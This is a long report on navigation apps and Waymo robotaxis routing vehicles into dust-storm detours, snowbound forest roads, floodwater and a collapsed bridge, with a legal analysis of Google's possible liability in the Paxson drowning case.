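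| | Freeway | Detour, as estimated | Detour, at 10 miles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 40 minutes | 64 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Dust storm | 120 minutes | 64 minutes | 240 minutes |

On an ordinary day the freeway is 24 minutes faster, so the wrong estimate for the detour does no harm. Few people drive the track, so few phones send readings that could correct the error. It starts to matter when the freeway slows down. During the storm, the detour saved time only for a car that could average more than 20 miles per hour. At 10 miles per hour it took two hours longer than the freeway, and at Easler's 2 miles per hour it would have taken 20 hours.

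Such errors are more likely to reach a driver because the program picks the route with the lowest estimated time. If a closure leaves twenty possible tracks, and the map has realistic times for nineteen of them and a far too short time for the last, the program recommends the last one. A map company that adds minor roads without checking them therefore makes it more likely that the program will recommend a route because its time was underestimated.

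Navigation apps have also sent drivers onto hazardous roads outside the desert, to avoid delays as well as closures. In June 2019, a crash blocked the main road to Denver's airport, and dozens of cars following a Google Maps detour got stuck on a muddy dirt road nearby, according to Apple World Today's *Google Maps detour drops dozens of Colorado vehicles into deep mud*. In March 2024, a driver in Oregon accepted a Google Maps detour around weather delays on Interstate 5. He drove about 5 miles up a mountain road before his pickup slid in the snow, according to the Douglas County Sheriff's Office's *Santa Rosa Man Rescued By SAR After Following GPS* (2024).

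A travel time also leaves out much of what a driver needs to know about a track. Readings from thousands of phones on a freeway give a good estimate of how fast any car can travel there, but the few readings from a track may come from high-clearance trucks in dry weather and are a poor guide for a family car in a storm.

Google has some information about road surfaces, since Lau wrote that Maps is less likely to recommend dirt roads. Either the map listed the Mojave track as an ordinary road, or the penalty for dirt roads was too small to outweigh the time saved.

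The time of year was the problem with a detour in Utah on New Year's Day 2024, six weeks after the Mojave detour. Google Maps correctly told a man driving alone that the Mirror Lake Highway was closed, although he misunderstood where the closure began. The alternative was a Forest Service road that is open for only part of the year, and his car got stuck on a snowmobile trail deep in the Uinta Mountains (KPCW, 2024).

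Cowboy State Daily's *German Tourists Get Stuck In Bighorns After Following Google Maps* (2026) describes two visitors to Wyoming's Bighorn Mountains whom Google Maps sent down a backcountry road instead of U.S. Highway 14. Two of their tires blew out, and volunteers on all-terrain vehicles brought the visitors out that evening. The owner of a local towing company said they should not have been on that road in that car. A different vehicle might have managed the road, so no single travel time could have been right for every driver.

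### Did the first drivers mislead the app?

Witman asks why the detour lasted so long when almost nobody was getting through. In principle, Google could have seen from its users' phones that nearly everyone was turning back.

The first drivers may have made the track look usable to the app. Before they arrived, it probably had little more than an assumed speed for the route. If the first few miles were in fair condition, phones crossing them would have reported good speeds, and an app that replaces assumed speeds with live readings would have treated that stretch as confirmed. The rough part farther on would still have had its assumed speed, especially if phones there had no signal. Obraczka, a researcher quoted by Inside Science, said that an app's server can take hours to register a problem in an area with poor phone coverage.

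The direction of travel may also have mattered. Witman saw cars moving easily onto the detour while the line coming back barely moved. If Google keeps separate times for the two directions of a road, as Waze does, its data would have shown a fast road for drivers starting the detour and a jam only for those returning. There would have been few new readings from beyond the point where people turned around. The program could have kept recommending the route even though its live data was accurate. Google would have had to compare the number of phones entering the track with the number reaching the far end to detect the failure.

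There is no direct evidence that any of this happened. Witman saw groups of cars still arriving during his two hours in the line but does not know why they came. According to Johnson (2023), in *Google Maps*, Easler told The Washington Post that her family assumed the road led somewhere because nobody was turning around. This is good evidence that drivers followed one another, which can happen whether or not their phones affect the app's estimates. Thai PBS World relayed a report that two phones running the same app showed different routes. The recommendation may have been changing from minute to minute, or the phones may have had different settings.

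### The Sierra Nevada in December 2021

In late December 2021, two years before the Mojave detour, a snowstorm in California's Sierra Nevada closed a 70-mile stretch of Interstate 80 from Colfax to the Nevada line, KQED reported. Google Maps offered routes over mountain roads. The Forest Service told drivers to ignore their GPS if it suggested Henness Pass, according to Jalopnik's *Google Maps Directed Drivers Down Dangerous Roads During Record Lake Tahoe Snowfall* (2021). Other drivers got directions along Marysville Road, a narrow two-lane road through the Tahoe National Forest. One traveler recalled an exasperated worker saying, as he turned cars back, "Everybody just keeps showing me their phones," according to Newser's *Drivers Say Google Maps Failed Them in Snowstorm*.

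The Washoe County Sheriff's Office had warned people on December 21 not to use Dog Valley Road or Henness Pass Road if the approaching storm closed the interstate (*Washoe County Sheriff’s Office warns drivers not to use Dog Valley Road*, 2021). In an earlier notice, the office said that its teams had gone out on dozens of searches and rescues on these roads since 2017. Both are dirt roads that offer a scenic drive in summer, but travel times that phones recorded accurately in July could be useless in December.

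Google had little time to react to the Mojave dust storm, but the danger in the Sierra was predictable from the season, the forecast and the sheriff's records. A rule excluding these two roads whenever snow closed Interstate 80 would have kept the app from recommending them. The sheriff's office was still issuing the same warning in March 2024.

The detours also created an externality, a danger to people who had not chosen to take them. Caltrans (the state's transportation department) and the Forest Service said that drivers trying to get around the closure could put snow-clearing crews at risk.

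Crystal Kolden, a fire researcher at the University of California, Merced, complained to Google that it was sending people "up a poorly maintained forest road to their death". The Map Room's *Google Rerouted Traffic Up Poorly Maintained Mountain Roads During a Blizzard* (2022) reproduced a post in which she urged the company to hire people who could account for winter storms in its code. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, lists the case under "lack of capability or robustness".

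Apple Maps made a similar mistake when weather closed Interstate 84 in eastern Oregon one December. It offered two drivers a forest road with a 23-mile stretch that nobody maintains in winter, and both got stuck. East Oregonian's *Phone failure* notes that much of the detour lies above 5,000 feet, where several feet of snow usually collect, though the route looks simple on a map.

### Deaths on remote roads

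Other drivers have died after getting stuck on remote roads. In March 2011, Albert and Rita Chretien, a couple from British Columbia, followed a GPS device onto a forest road in northern Nevada, where their van got stuck. Albert left on foot to find help and died. Rita stayed with the van and survived for seven weeks until hunters found her. The Arizona Department of Transportation describes another couple who nearly died. The woman got frostbite while walking 26 miles for help, and her husband contacted rescuers only after climbing high enough to get a phone signal.

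It is often hard to tell how much the directions contributed to such a death. James Kim died in the mountains of southern Oregon in 2006 after his family missed a highway exit and took a road that snow had blocked. The official autopsy found that he died of hypothermia, but it could not show why the family took that road. They had been using a paper map, which, like an app, can show a summer road as an ordinary connection between two towns. An app also gives a precise arrival time, which makes the road look recently checked, and it can give the same directions to hundreds of drivers within an hour.

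### What officials asked for

Officials mostly directed their requests at drivers. Caltrans told them to stay on highways and look for alternatives there. A sheriff's sergeant quoted by the Arizona Department of Transportation recommended setting devices to the shortest time instead of the shortest distance, because the fastest route generally stays on paved or well-maintained roads. This advice is sensible on a normal day but fails when the highway is blocked, because the paved route then loses its usual speed advantage.

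Arizona has had repeated trouble with such detours. In March 2025, snow closed Interstate 40, and drivers trying to get around the closure got stuck in snow and mud on Drake Road. Their phones had recommended the road although it was closed too, according to the Yavapai County Sheriff's Office's *WEATHER ISSUES CAUSE STRANDED VEHICLES ON DRAKE RD* (2025). The office called it an ongoing issue. It happened again a week later, when several drivers ignored signs and went around barricades, and the sheriff's office said that blaming a GPS system was "no excuse". That is fair criticism of drivers who pass a barricade, but it does not apply to someone on an unmarked track with no sign of a closure. In the summer of 2026, an Arizona sheriff again warned people about Google Maps, Pujol reported.

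Google's stated policy does not rule out more such cases. After a driver in a small Toyota got stuck on a rocky dirt road in Utah in July 2024, a Google spokesperson told Fox News that "whenever possible we aim to route drivers on paved roads". That may not be possible when the only direct paved road is closed.

### Giving no route

An app could also report that it has no safe route. Routing programs rarely do so, because they return a route whenever roads that the map lists as open connect the start to the destination.

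Waiting is often the best choice, but the program does not compare it with the detours because its graph contains only roads. Adding waiting as an option would not have prevented the Mojave detour. If the app had predicted that the freeway would reopen in three hours, it would still have chosen a detour that it estimated at 64 minutes. The program would also need a rule for judging how reliable the estimate is. For instance, it could reject any route with several miles of unpaved road if no phone had recently recorded a complete trip along it, unless the driver's trip started or ended on that road. If this removed every route, the app would show the closure and advise the driver to wait.

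Such a rule would sometimes exclude a usable road. Locals with suitable vehicles use many of these tracks safely, and a person fleeing a fire may need one even if nobody has driven it that week. Some travelers would find the track on the map and take it anyway. An app could reduce these problems by showing the road on request, with a warning that it is unpaved and that its travel time is a guess.

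Drivers may also object to the routes that remain. Orr (2023) reports in *Google Maps Still Sending Drivers To Unmaintained Dirt Roads During Blizzards* that in the summer of 2022, navigation apps wrongly sent people off Interstate 80 in Wyoming and through Colorado, which added eight hours to the trip and led to jokes. That December, nine motorists in the same part of Wyoming followed their navigation systems onto unmaintained dirt roads and got stranded in a blizzard. Eight extra hours on paved roads or a night in a motel would have been better for them.

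## Floodwater: drivers in Kerala and robotaxis in the United States

Floodwater can cover a city street so quickly that a road that was dry when a trip began is under water by the time the car reaches it. A routing program chooses the road in advance, but the driver of an ordinary car can disregard the directions and decide at the water's edge whether to go on. In a robotaxi, software makes both decisions.

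In the Indian state of Kerala, people using Google Maps have driven into rivers and streams during the monsoon. In the United States, driverless taxis from Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, have entered floodwater or stalled in it in several cities.

### A river that looked like a road

At about 12:30 a.m. on October 1, 2023, a car with five people in it went into the Periyar river at Gothuruth, near Kochi. Two young doctors, Advaith and Ajmal, drowned. Residents and firefighters rescued the other three. The group was returning to Kodungallur from a birthday celebration, according to Kerala Kaumudi (2023), a local newspaper. It was raining heavily and the driver could see very little.

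The survivors told police that they had been using Google Maps, Deccan Herald reported, but accounts differ on what the app showed near the river. NDTV's *2 Kerala Doctors Die As Car Falls In River* reports that, according to police, the driver missed a left turn that the app suggested and went straight on, which would mean the car reached the river by leaving the app's route. According to Kerala Kaumudi, the road to Kodungallur branches off to the right half a kilometer before the river, and the map pointed left, which would mean the app gave a wrong direction. The two accounts may also describe different moments, since an app calculates a new route after a missed turn. A record of the directions would settle the matter, but South First's *Death of two Kerala doctors sparks a debate* (2023), which covers the dispute at length, contains no statement from Google.

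The three survivors said that the driver had mistaken the river for a waterlogged road, and that the navigation app had nothing to do with the deaths. Their account deserves more weight than the social media posts that blamed the app, because they were the only living witnesses to what happened in the car and had no obvious reason to protect Google.

The two doctors drowned in the Periyar, a permanent river that the map showed in the correct place, so better flood data would not have saved them. Rain and darkness made the river look like a flooded road, which a driver in the monsoon might reasonably expect to cross. According to News On AIR's *2 drown as car falls into Periyar river in Kerala*, the dead end had warning boards but no barricades, and the boards probably went unnoticed. The map shows both the end of the road and the river bank, so even without weather data, an app could sound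 a warning whenever a car approaches the end of a road that stops at water.

A similar crash happened in the same district on the night of August 2, 2026. Four young people were driving from Vadattupara to Kuruppampady using Google Maps when they lost their way and their car fell into a stream near Kalladu bridge in Keerampara, according to the Malayalam-language news outlet Metro Vaartha (2026). Heavy rain had filled the stream. All four swam ashore, but the current carried the car away, and it was found hours later. It is unclear whether the app directed them toward the stream or they had strayed from its route.

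Kerala had seen such cases before. South First describes a family who lost their way in August 2022 while following Google Maps and drove into a canal at about 10:30 p.m. The car drifted 300 meters before residents secured it with a rope and rescued everyone, including a three-month-old baby. In 2023, three people followed the app in darkness and mist to a water-filled trench, 30 feet deep, that builders had dug for a bridge. The driver noticed it only at the edge. All three survived. Minutes after their rescue, residents turned back six more people who had arrived by the same route, which the app apparently still recommended.

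The day after the two doctors drowned, the Kerala Police advised drivers to avoid unfamiliar routes during the monsoon. They said that diversions might be missing from the map and that a route with less traffic was not necessarily safer. The second warning also applies to the evacuated streets of Bel-Air. The police also asked drivers to report blocked roads through the app, which helps later drivers.

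### Why floods are hard to detect

Road maps and closure feeds do not show water depth. Reporting a flooded road as closed takes time, and the depth changes in the meantime. For example, an underpass that fills at 2 centimeters a minute can be dry when a 20-minute trip begins and 40 centimeters deep when the car arrives.

That is enough to float many cars. A car 4.5 meters long and 1.8 meters wide covers about 8 square meters, so each 10 centimeters of water above the level of its floor supports about 800 kilograms. If the car weighs 1,600 kilograms and its floor is 20 centimeters above the road, it floats in water about 40 centimeters deep, provided little has leaked in. The tires lose much of their grip before that, and a current can then push the car sideways.

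Probe data also lags behind rising floodwater. The last cars through the underpass may have reported nearly normal speeds, so an app could show the road as open for several minutes after it became impassable.

Weather data is too coarse to make up for this. Waymo (2022) explained that weather stations are typically at airports and often miss conditions on nearby streets. One station in the San Francisco Bay Area stands on a mountain at 3,553 feet, above most of the region's clouds. The company was therefore introducing its own weather map. Even exact rainfall data does not give the depth of water on a street, which also depends on drains and dips in the road.

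A camera records only the surface of floodwater, so muddy water 10 centimeters deep can look the same as water a meter deep. UPI (2026) noted that shallow-looking water can conceal stalled vehicles, washed-out pavement or fast currents, which endanger both human drivers and automated systems.

A vehicle with a detailed map could in principle calculate the depth of floodwater. Still water is level, so the point where it meets the road gives the height of the whole surface. If the map shows that the lowest point of an underpass is 90 centimeters below that point, the water there is 90 centimeters deep. The calculation needs accurate road heights, and it fails if the water has washed away the pavement or is flowing quickly down a slope.

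### The San Antonio recall

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle slowed down at a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road in San Antonio, Texas, then drove into the water. The flood swept it away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was injured. It was the city's second recent case of a Waymo vehicle having trouble with floodwater, according to a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes*.

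Four days later, Waymo's safety board decided on a recall. The company's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It covers 3,791 vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect. On faster roads, a vehicle that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane "may slow but not stop".

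The San Antonio vehicle had therefore detected the danger. Its software treated possibly impassable water much as a routing program treats a penalty, as a drawback that required lower speed but still allowed the vehicle to drive on. Stopping would have required a hard constraint. The Next Web similarly described the fault as the lack of a hard-stop condition for water in the vehicle's path.

Waymo made an interim change to every affected vehicle on the day of the accident. It used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where and when the vehicles could operate, to keep them off faster roads when flooding was likely. But Waymo was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA's reply of May 11, published as *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), marked the filing "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report. In a statement carried by Traffic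 Technology Today, Waymo said it was working on "additional software safeguards".

Another Waymo recall from 2026, concerning freeway construction zones, gives an idea of what a finished remedy contains. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company's new software recognized these zones better and reduced speed when a vehicle might be in one. Unlike the interim flood measures, it changed how the vehicle behaved once it reached the hazard.

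### Atlanta, one month later

The interim measures were in place on Wednesday, May 20, when a downpour flooded streets in Atlanta. An unoccupied Waymo vehicle got stuck and the company had to recover it, according to Associated Press' *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas*. Footage showed a vehicle in water almost up to its headlights, Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported. Waymo said "a handful" of others were temporarily held up.

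AJC (2026) described the ride of one passenger that day, Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. A trip that normally takes 20 minutes lasted two and a half hours, and her vehicle got stuck three times. The first time, it drove into a flooded church parking lot while trying to pull over for safety, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it entered a flooded road at normal speed, stopped in the water for 5 to 10 minutes and then drove out. The third time, under a bridge, it took the right lane, where the water was deeper, while other cars were getting through fairly easily in the left lane. An agent had to reverse it again.

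Waymo said that the storm had flooded Atlanta before any flash flood advisory went out, and that official alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. Waymo's account explains why the vehicles were on the road, but not why they drove into the water. A restriction based on flood forecasts cannot protect a vehicle from an unpredicted flood, so the vehicle's safety then depends on whether it stops. AJC also asked how a vehicle would respond to flooding that no weather service can forecast, such as from a broken water main, but Waymo did not answer.

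Knudsen's ride also suggests that the problem was wider than the one the recall addressed. The filing described vehicles on faster roads that detected water, slowed down and kept going. Her robotaxi entered the second flood at normal speed, so its software had either failed to detect the water or classified it as passable.

Waymo suspended service in Atlanta and, with more storms in the forecast, in Texas. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* counted five cities, and Semafor later counted six. Atlanta's service resumed within days. Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, told AJC that this was too soon and that Waymo should have to show that its cars can drive safely in bad weather, just as people must pass a test to get a license. Driving tests do not include floodwater either, but bad judgment by Waymo's software can affect thousands of cars rather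 than one.

### San Francisco, November 2026

Robotaxis failed in a different way during the storm that flooded parts of San Francisco on November 18, 2026. At about 10:20 a.m., water was spouting from manholes on Oak Street and had flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo vehicle stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A city supervisor said that several Waymo vehicles had stalled on the street. Elsewhere in the city, passenger Edward Frazer had spent an hour and a half on a ride from North Beach to Mission Bay. The vehicle had pulled over more than ten times, and he could no longer reach customer support.

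*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several of the vehicles had caused traffic jams. Waymo suspended service at about 11 a.m. The company said it had tracked the storm in advance and had already reduced the number of vehicles on the road, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026), an entry in an incident registry. The registry also lists a second disabled vehicle, on Bayshore Boulevard.

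The vehicle on Oak Street stopped, which the one in San Antonio had failed to do. Stopping was a mistake too, but a much safer one. At about 10:35 that morning, firefighters rescued two people stuck in their cars in floodwater elsewhere in the city. But a stop in slow traffic on a city street is weak evidence that Waymo had fixed a defect that appeared on faster roads. The stop also forced the drivers behind to wait or go through deeper water. A vehicle that stops for water needs a way to turn around or at least to clear the lane.

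The table shows the two decisions separately. A failure in the middle column means only that the route led to water, whether or not anyone could have known in time.

| Incident | Choice of road | Decision at the water |
|---|---|---|
| Gothuruth, October 2023 | Disputed | Failed: the driver took the river for a road |
| San Antonio, April 2026 | Failed | Failed: the vehicle detected the water, slowed and went in |
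| Knudsen's ride, May 2026 | Failed | Failed three times |
| Keerampara, August 2026 | Unclear | Failed, for unknown reasons |
| Oak Street, November 2026 | Failed | The vehicle stopped, but in a usable lane |
| Frazer's ride, November 2026 | Failed repeatedly | The vehicle kept pulling over |

Water can rise faster than any data feed is updated, so even a good routing program will sometimes send a car toward a flood. The amount of harm then depends on whether the car stops at the water. Two people died in Gothuruth, where the driver kept going, while in San Francisco the vehicles mostly stopped and the main harm was lost time.

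### A driver who can refuse and a fleet that can stop

A human driver can use information that the software does not have or does not use, such as how high the water reaches on other cars' wheels or a pedestrian's shouted warning. Knudsen saw traffic moving through the left lane under the bridge but could not steer toward it. On Oak Street, a bystander named Julia Daniel saw that the vehicle was blocking the shallowest lane. She could have told a human driver to move, but instead she posted a video on X and asked Waymo, "What is your plan here?"

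Remote staff can replace some of this judgment, but in a storm many vehicles need help at once. If a city has 500 robotaxis and each needs one five-minute call every ten hours, about four agents can handle the resulting 50 calls an hour. Frazer's vehicle pulled over more than six times an hour. If every vehicle did the same and each stop led to a call, there would be at least 3,000 calls an hour, and the company would need at least 250 agents. Many stops probably require no call, but Frazer guessed that he could not get through because too many calls were coming in at once.

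The Kerala drownings show the risk of relying too much on drivers to refuse a dangerous route. The driver was free to stop and had a strong reason to, but could not see what was ahead. Rain and darkness can obscure a driver's view as easily as a camera's. Software could at least have compared the car's position with the river on the map.

A fleet operator can close a road to all its vehicles at once. Human drivers can go around a barricade, as some did on Drake Road in Arizona, and a closure in one navigation app may never reach people who use another. When Waymo restricted its vehicles on April 20, the limits applied across the fleet that day, and no driver could override them.

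Waymo can also suspend all trips, an option that routing programs normally do not consider. It paused service in San Francisco on Christmas Day 2025 after a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Five days after the Oak Street jam, it stopped service across the Bay Area at 4 a.m., before the next storms arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that the company cited forecasts of heavy rain and exceptionally high tides. The shutdown was a hard constraint on the whole region, and it did not require Waymo to estimate the depth of water on any street.

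Central control also has drawbacks. Some human drivers turn back where others go on, but vehicles with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions, which is why the recall covered the whole driverless fleet. The pause on November 18 also came too late to prevent vehicles from stalling, about 40 minutes after the jam on Oak Street.

Pausing robotaxi service early leaves some people without rides, even if the flood never comes. This did fairly little harm before Thanksgiving, because officials were asking people to avoid nonessential travel anyway. It would do much more harm during an evacuation, when a paused fleet could leave people who do not own cars stranded in the flood zone.

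## Two missing bridges and the question of liability

Floodwater can cover a road faster than a map company can record it, but the bridge over Snow Creek in Hickory, North Carolina, had been missing for about nine years when Philip Paxson drove off its edge and drowned. His family said he was following Google Maps. Two years after his death, three men died at a broken bridge near Bareilly in northern India. The first case led to a civil lawsuit and the second to a criminal investigation. Both raised the question of how to divide the blame among the people in charge of the road, the map company and the driver.

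### The bridge over Snow Creek

Paxson was a medical device salesman with two young daughters. On September 30, 2022, the family went to a birthday party at a house he had never visited, about ten minutes' drive from home. His wife, Alicia, left first with the children and took a route that did not pass the bridge, according to the legal information site Enjuris. Paxson stayed to clean up and left at about 11 p.m. It was raining and the road was unlit. His Jeep fell about 20 feet, and troopers did not find it until 9:45 the next morning, WSOC-TV (2022) reported.

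The bridge had collapsed in 2013, but Google Maps continued to show it as a usable road. On September 22, 2020, a Hickory resident reported the error through the app's "Suggest an edit" feature, and Google confirmed by email that the report was in review. The resident sent another report on November 11. Paxson died 738 days after the first report. Techdirt's *Can Google Be Held Liable For Man Who Died Following Google Maps* notes that his family's lawyers found the bridge still listed as drivable in April 2023. The 2023 listing cannot have caused his death, but it makes it less likely that the first report was simply lost.

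The family sued in a state court in Wake County on September 19, 2023. According to Schoenbaum (2023), the suit claims Google was negligent because it had learned of the collapse and failed to update its navigation system. The suit also alleges gross negligence and willful or wanton conduct, which are harder to prove but matter a great deal in North Carolina. The other defendants are Google's parent company, Alphabet, and two companies and a man who, the family says, owned or controlled the bridge and the surrounding land.

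Google expressed sympathy and said that it aimed to provide accurate routes and was reviewing the lawsuit, according to WHYY's *Google sued for negligence after man drove off collapsed bridge* (2023). Since then, neither a ruling on Google's liability nor a settlement appears to have become public. The legal arguments below are therefore those each side could make, judged by how courts have decided similar cases.

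### The missing barriers

A barricade would probably have saved Paxson regardless of what his phone showed. The creek had barriers in 2014, but troopers told WSOC-TV that vandals had reportedly damaged them and that they were gone by the night of the crash. The state did not maintain the road, which was also outside the city limits. A Highway Patrol sergeant said the developer should have put up a barrier because the land was private. WHYY reported that the original developer's company had dissolved by then.

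The claim against the owners is the more conventional part of the suit. Landowners in North Carolina owe reasonable care to everyone lawfully on their property, and a 20-foot drop at the end of an open road is an obvious danger. But the owners can dispute that they controlled the bridge. Weeks after Paxson's death, his lawyers were still working with real estate experts to find out who was responsible for the road.

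Uncertainty about the owners makes Google a more important defendant. North Carolina generally holds people who jointly cause an injury liable for the whole of it, so the family could collect the full damages from whichever defendant can pay. That defendant could then ask the others to contribute, but a dissolved company has no money to contribute.

### Did Google owe Paxson a duty of care?

A negligence claim has four elements. The defendant must have owed the injured person a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them, and must have breached it. The breach must have caused the injury, and the injury must have led to a loss. McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023), written for business law classes, uses the Paxson suit to teach duty and breach. Duty often decides claims against technology companies, because a judge can rule that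 the company owed none and end the case before a jury hears any evidence.

The closest American precedent is *Rosenberg v. Harwood*. In January 2009, Lauren Rosenberg asked Google Maps for walking directions in Park City, Utah. The directions took her along a highway without sidewalks, where a car hit her. She sued Google and the driver, Patrick Harwood. According to Enjuris, a Utah trial court ruled in 2011 that Google had owed her no duty. The court regarded Google as a publisher that makes information available to everyone, and held that tailoring the directions to her request did not change this.

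*Rosenberg* helps Google but does not decide the Paxson case, because a Utah trial court's ruling does not bind a court in North Carolina. The facts also differ. A pedestrian can see that a highway has no sidewalk, and nobody had warned Google about that stretch. In Hickory, at least one resident had told the company that the road it was recommending did not exist.

Paxson's lawyers can also draw on a general rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. Someone who carelessly gives false information, even for free, can be liable if another person reasonably relies on it and is physically harmed. On its face, this covers a driver who follows directions to a missing bridge. But courts have been reluctant to apply the rule to publishers, since a publisher who had to verify every statement for every reader would publish much less.

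Georgia's highest court took a broad view of duty in a case about another phone app. In 2015 a 19-year-old driver traveling at about 107 mph hit Wentworth Maynard's car and left him with permanent brain damage. Maynard and his wife alleged that she was trying to record a speed above 100 mph with Snapchat's speed display. *Snapchat settles lawsuit over the app's discontinued speed filter* (Manins, 2026) reports that the Georgia Supreme Court held in 2022 that manufacturers must use reasonable care in design to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks. The ruling covers people injured by an app's users, such as Maynard, as well as the users themselves. Snapchat settled just before a trial due to start on November 2, 2026, without admitting liability.

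### User reports as notice

Whether a company acted carelessly depends on what it knew. Lawyers distinguish actual notice, meaning someone told the company about the danger, from constructive notice, meaning a reasonably careful company would have found out.

The resident's reports are the best evidence of actual notice. Google can reply that an automatic email does not prove that any employee read them. This reply is weak because Google invited the reports and provided the form, and because accepting it would make companies safer from lawsuits if they ignored the reports they receive. Techdirt offers a better defense, that Google receives many suggested edits and cannot trust them all. For instance, people have used the feature to sabotage competitors. The first report also arrived during the pandemic, when checking a road in person may have been harder.

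A well-known formula helps to weigh this argument. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

Suppose it costs $20 to compare a report of a missing bridge with satellite images and local news, and only one such report in 100 is true. Google would then spend $2,000 for each real hazard it found. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, checking is worthwhile as long as a missing bridge left on the map has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing someone. These numbers are invented, but large changes in them wouldn't alter the conclusion. The volume of reports is a good reason to check a shop's opening hours last, but it doesn't justify leaving a report of a missing bridge unanswered for two years.

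A commenter on Techdirt's article asked how often Google would have to check every minor road in the country to avoid liability. A duty based on notice would not require regular checks, only that Google respond to reports within a reasonable time. A driver who reached a collapsed bridge before anyone had reported the collapse would have no claim on this ground.

The argument for constructive notice rests on probe data. Paxson's lawyers say that Google should have noticed from its traffic data that nobody had driven across the bridge since 2013. Even on a quiet road, nine years without a phone crossing is significant. If only one Google Maps user a month had normally crossed, there would have been about 108 crossings in that time. But Google would have needed a program to look for roads with no traffic, and the program would also have flagged many private lanes that were passable but unused.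 A more specific sign of an impassable bridge would be drivers turning around in front of it after the app told them to cross. The lawsuit could reveal whether Google's records contain such reversals at Snow Creek.

### Causation

The family also has to prove that the directions caused the crash, which requires evidence that Paxson was following them. Soon after his death, the family's lawyer believed, but did not know, that he had been using GPS, and divers were still searching the creek for his phone. Google's records could show whether he had requested a route, and which one. The app's part in the Gothuruth drownings in Kerala remains in dispute because there is no such record.

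If Paxson was following the directions, the rest of the causal chain is fairly strong. He did not know the neighborhood, and his wife had gotten home safely another way. If the map had shown the bridge as closed, the app would have sent him along a different road.

American law allows an injury to have several legal causes, and one party's carelessness does not excuse another who could have foreseen it. That rule weakens the argument Google could make that the missing barrier, not the map, was the real cause. The owners' failure to replace a barricade was foreseeable, and a map company that knows a bridge is out can hardly assume that nobody will reach the edge.

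### The driver's own fault

Drivers have to watch the road, which Techdirt considers the main obstacle to the claim against Google. It points out that the Jeep must have had headlights and that a daylight photo appears to show trees or large weeds growing across the old roadway. It concludes that Google is unlikely to be held liable.

How much fault this implies depends on the driver's speed and on the distance at which the gap became visible. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a wet road needs roughly the following distances to stop, assuming the car slows by about 13 feet per second every second:

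| Speed | Reaction | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 44 feet | 33 feet | 77 feet |
| 25 mph | 55 feet | 52 feet | 107 feet |
| 35 mph | 77 feet | 101 feet | 178 feet |

If Paxson could have recognized the gap from 160 feet away, he could have stopped at 25 mph but not at 35. But a hole in the ground reflects almost no light, and rain makes it harder to see. If he could have recognized it only from 80 feet away, even 25 mph was too fast. A reasonable driver might not go that slowly on a road that appeared open because it was on the map and had no barrier.

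This matters more in North Carolina than almost anywhere else in the United States. Under the state's rule of contributory negligence, which McGraw Hill's article also discusses, an injured person whose own carelessness contributed to the injury normally recovers nothing. Most states reduce the award instead. Here is what a family would receive for a loss of $1 million under three rules:

| Driver's share of the fault | Contributory negligence (North Carolina) | Reduced award, barred above half (many states) | Reduced award, no bar (California) |
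|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 10% | $0 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| 60% | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |

Under the ordinary rule, the family would therefore get nothing even if a jury put 90% of the blame on Google and the owners. The rule has an exception for defendants who were grossly negligent or whose conduct was willful or wanton, which is why the lawsuit alleges both. In North Carolina, gross negligence roughly means consciously or recklessly disregarding the safety of others, and reviewing edits slowly would not qualify. The two reports from 2020 help to show that Google was careless, and they are also the main evidence that it knew enough for the exception to apply.

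Google has a related defense in the Google Maps terms of service, which warn that actual conditions may differ from the map and tell people to use their own judgment and accept the risk. Such clauses are useful against complaints about a missed flight but less reliable after a death, because American courts read waivers of negligence narrowly and generally refuse to enforce them for gross negligence. It is also not clear that a user who clicks past a warning that roads may have changed has agreed to let the company ignore a report about a specific road. The terms cannot bind someone who never accepted them, such as a pedestrian hit by a misdirected car.

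### Service, publication or product

In many states, a person injured by a defective product can win a lawsuit without proving carelessness, under a rule called strict liability. The rule generally does not apply to services, where the customer has to show that the provider was careless. Publishers of mistaken information have still stronger protection. After the Paxson suit, Wasser (2023) asked in *Can Google Maps be held liable for negligence?* which of these categories GPS directions belong to.

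The best argument for treating a digital map as a product comes from aviation. In 1964 an airliner whose crew was using a chart made by Jeppesen crashed on its approach to Las Vegas, killing all 29 people on board. One drawing on the chart covered 15 miles around the airport and another covered 3 miles, but the two appeared to have the same scale. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the finding that this presentation made the chart a defective product, even though the individual figures on it were correct.

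*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) went further, upholding a verdict against Jeppesen over a chart based on a faulty government procedure. A cargo plane had hit a mountain in Alaska while its crew was using the chart. Jeppesen argued that it had accurately reproduced official data, but the same court held the company liable because it had turned the data into its own product and had the means to detect errors and ask for corrections. A map company that blames the road-closure data it receives would face the same objection.

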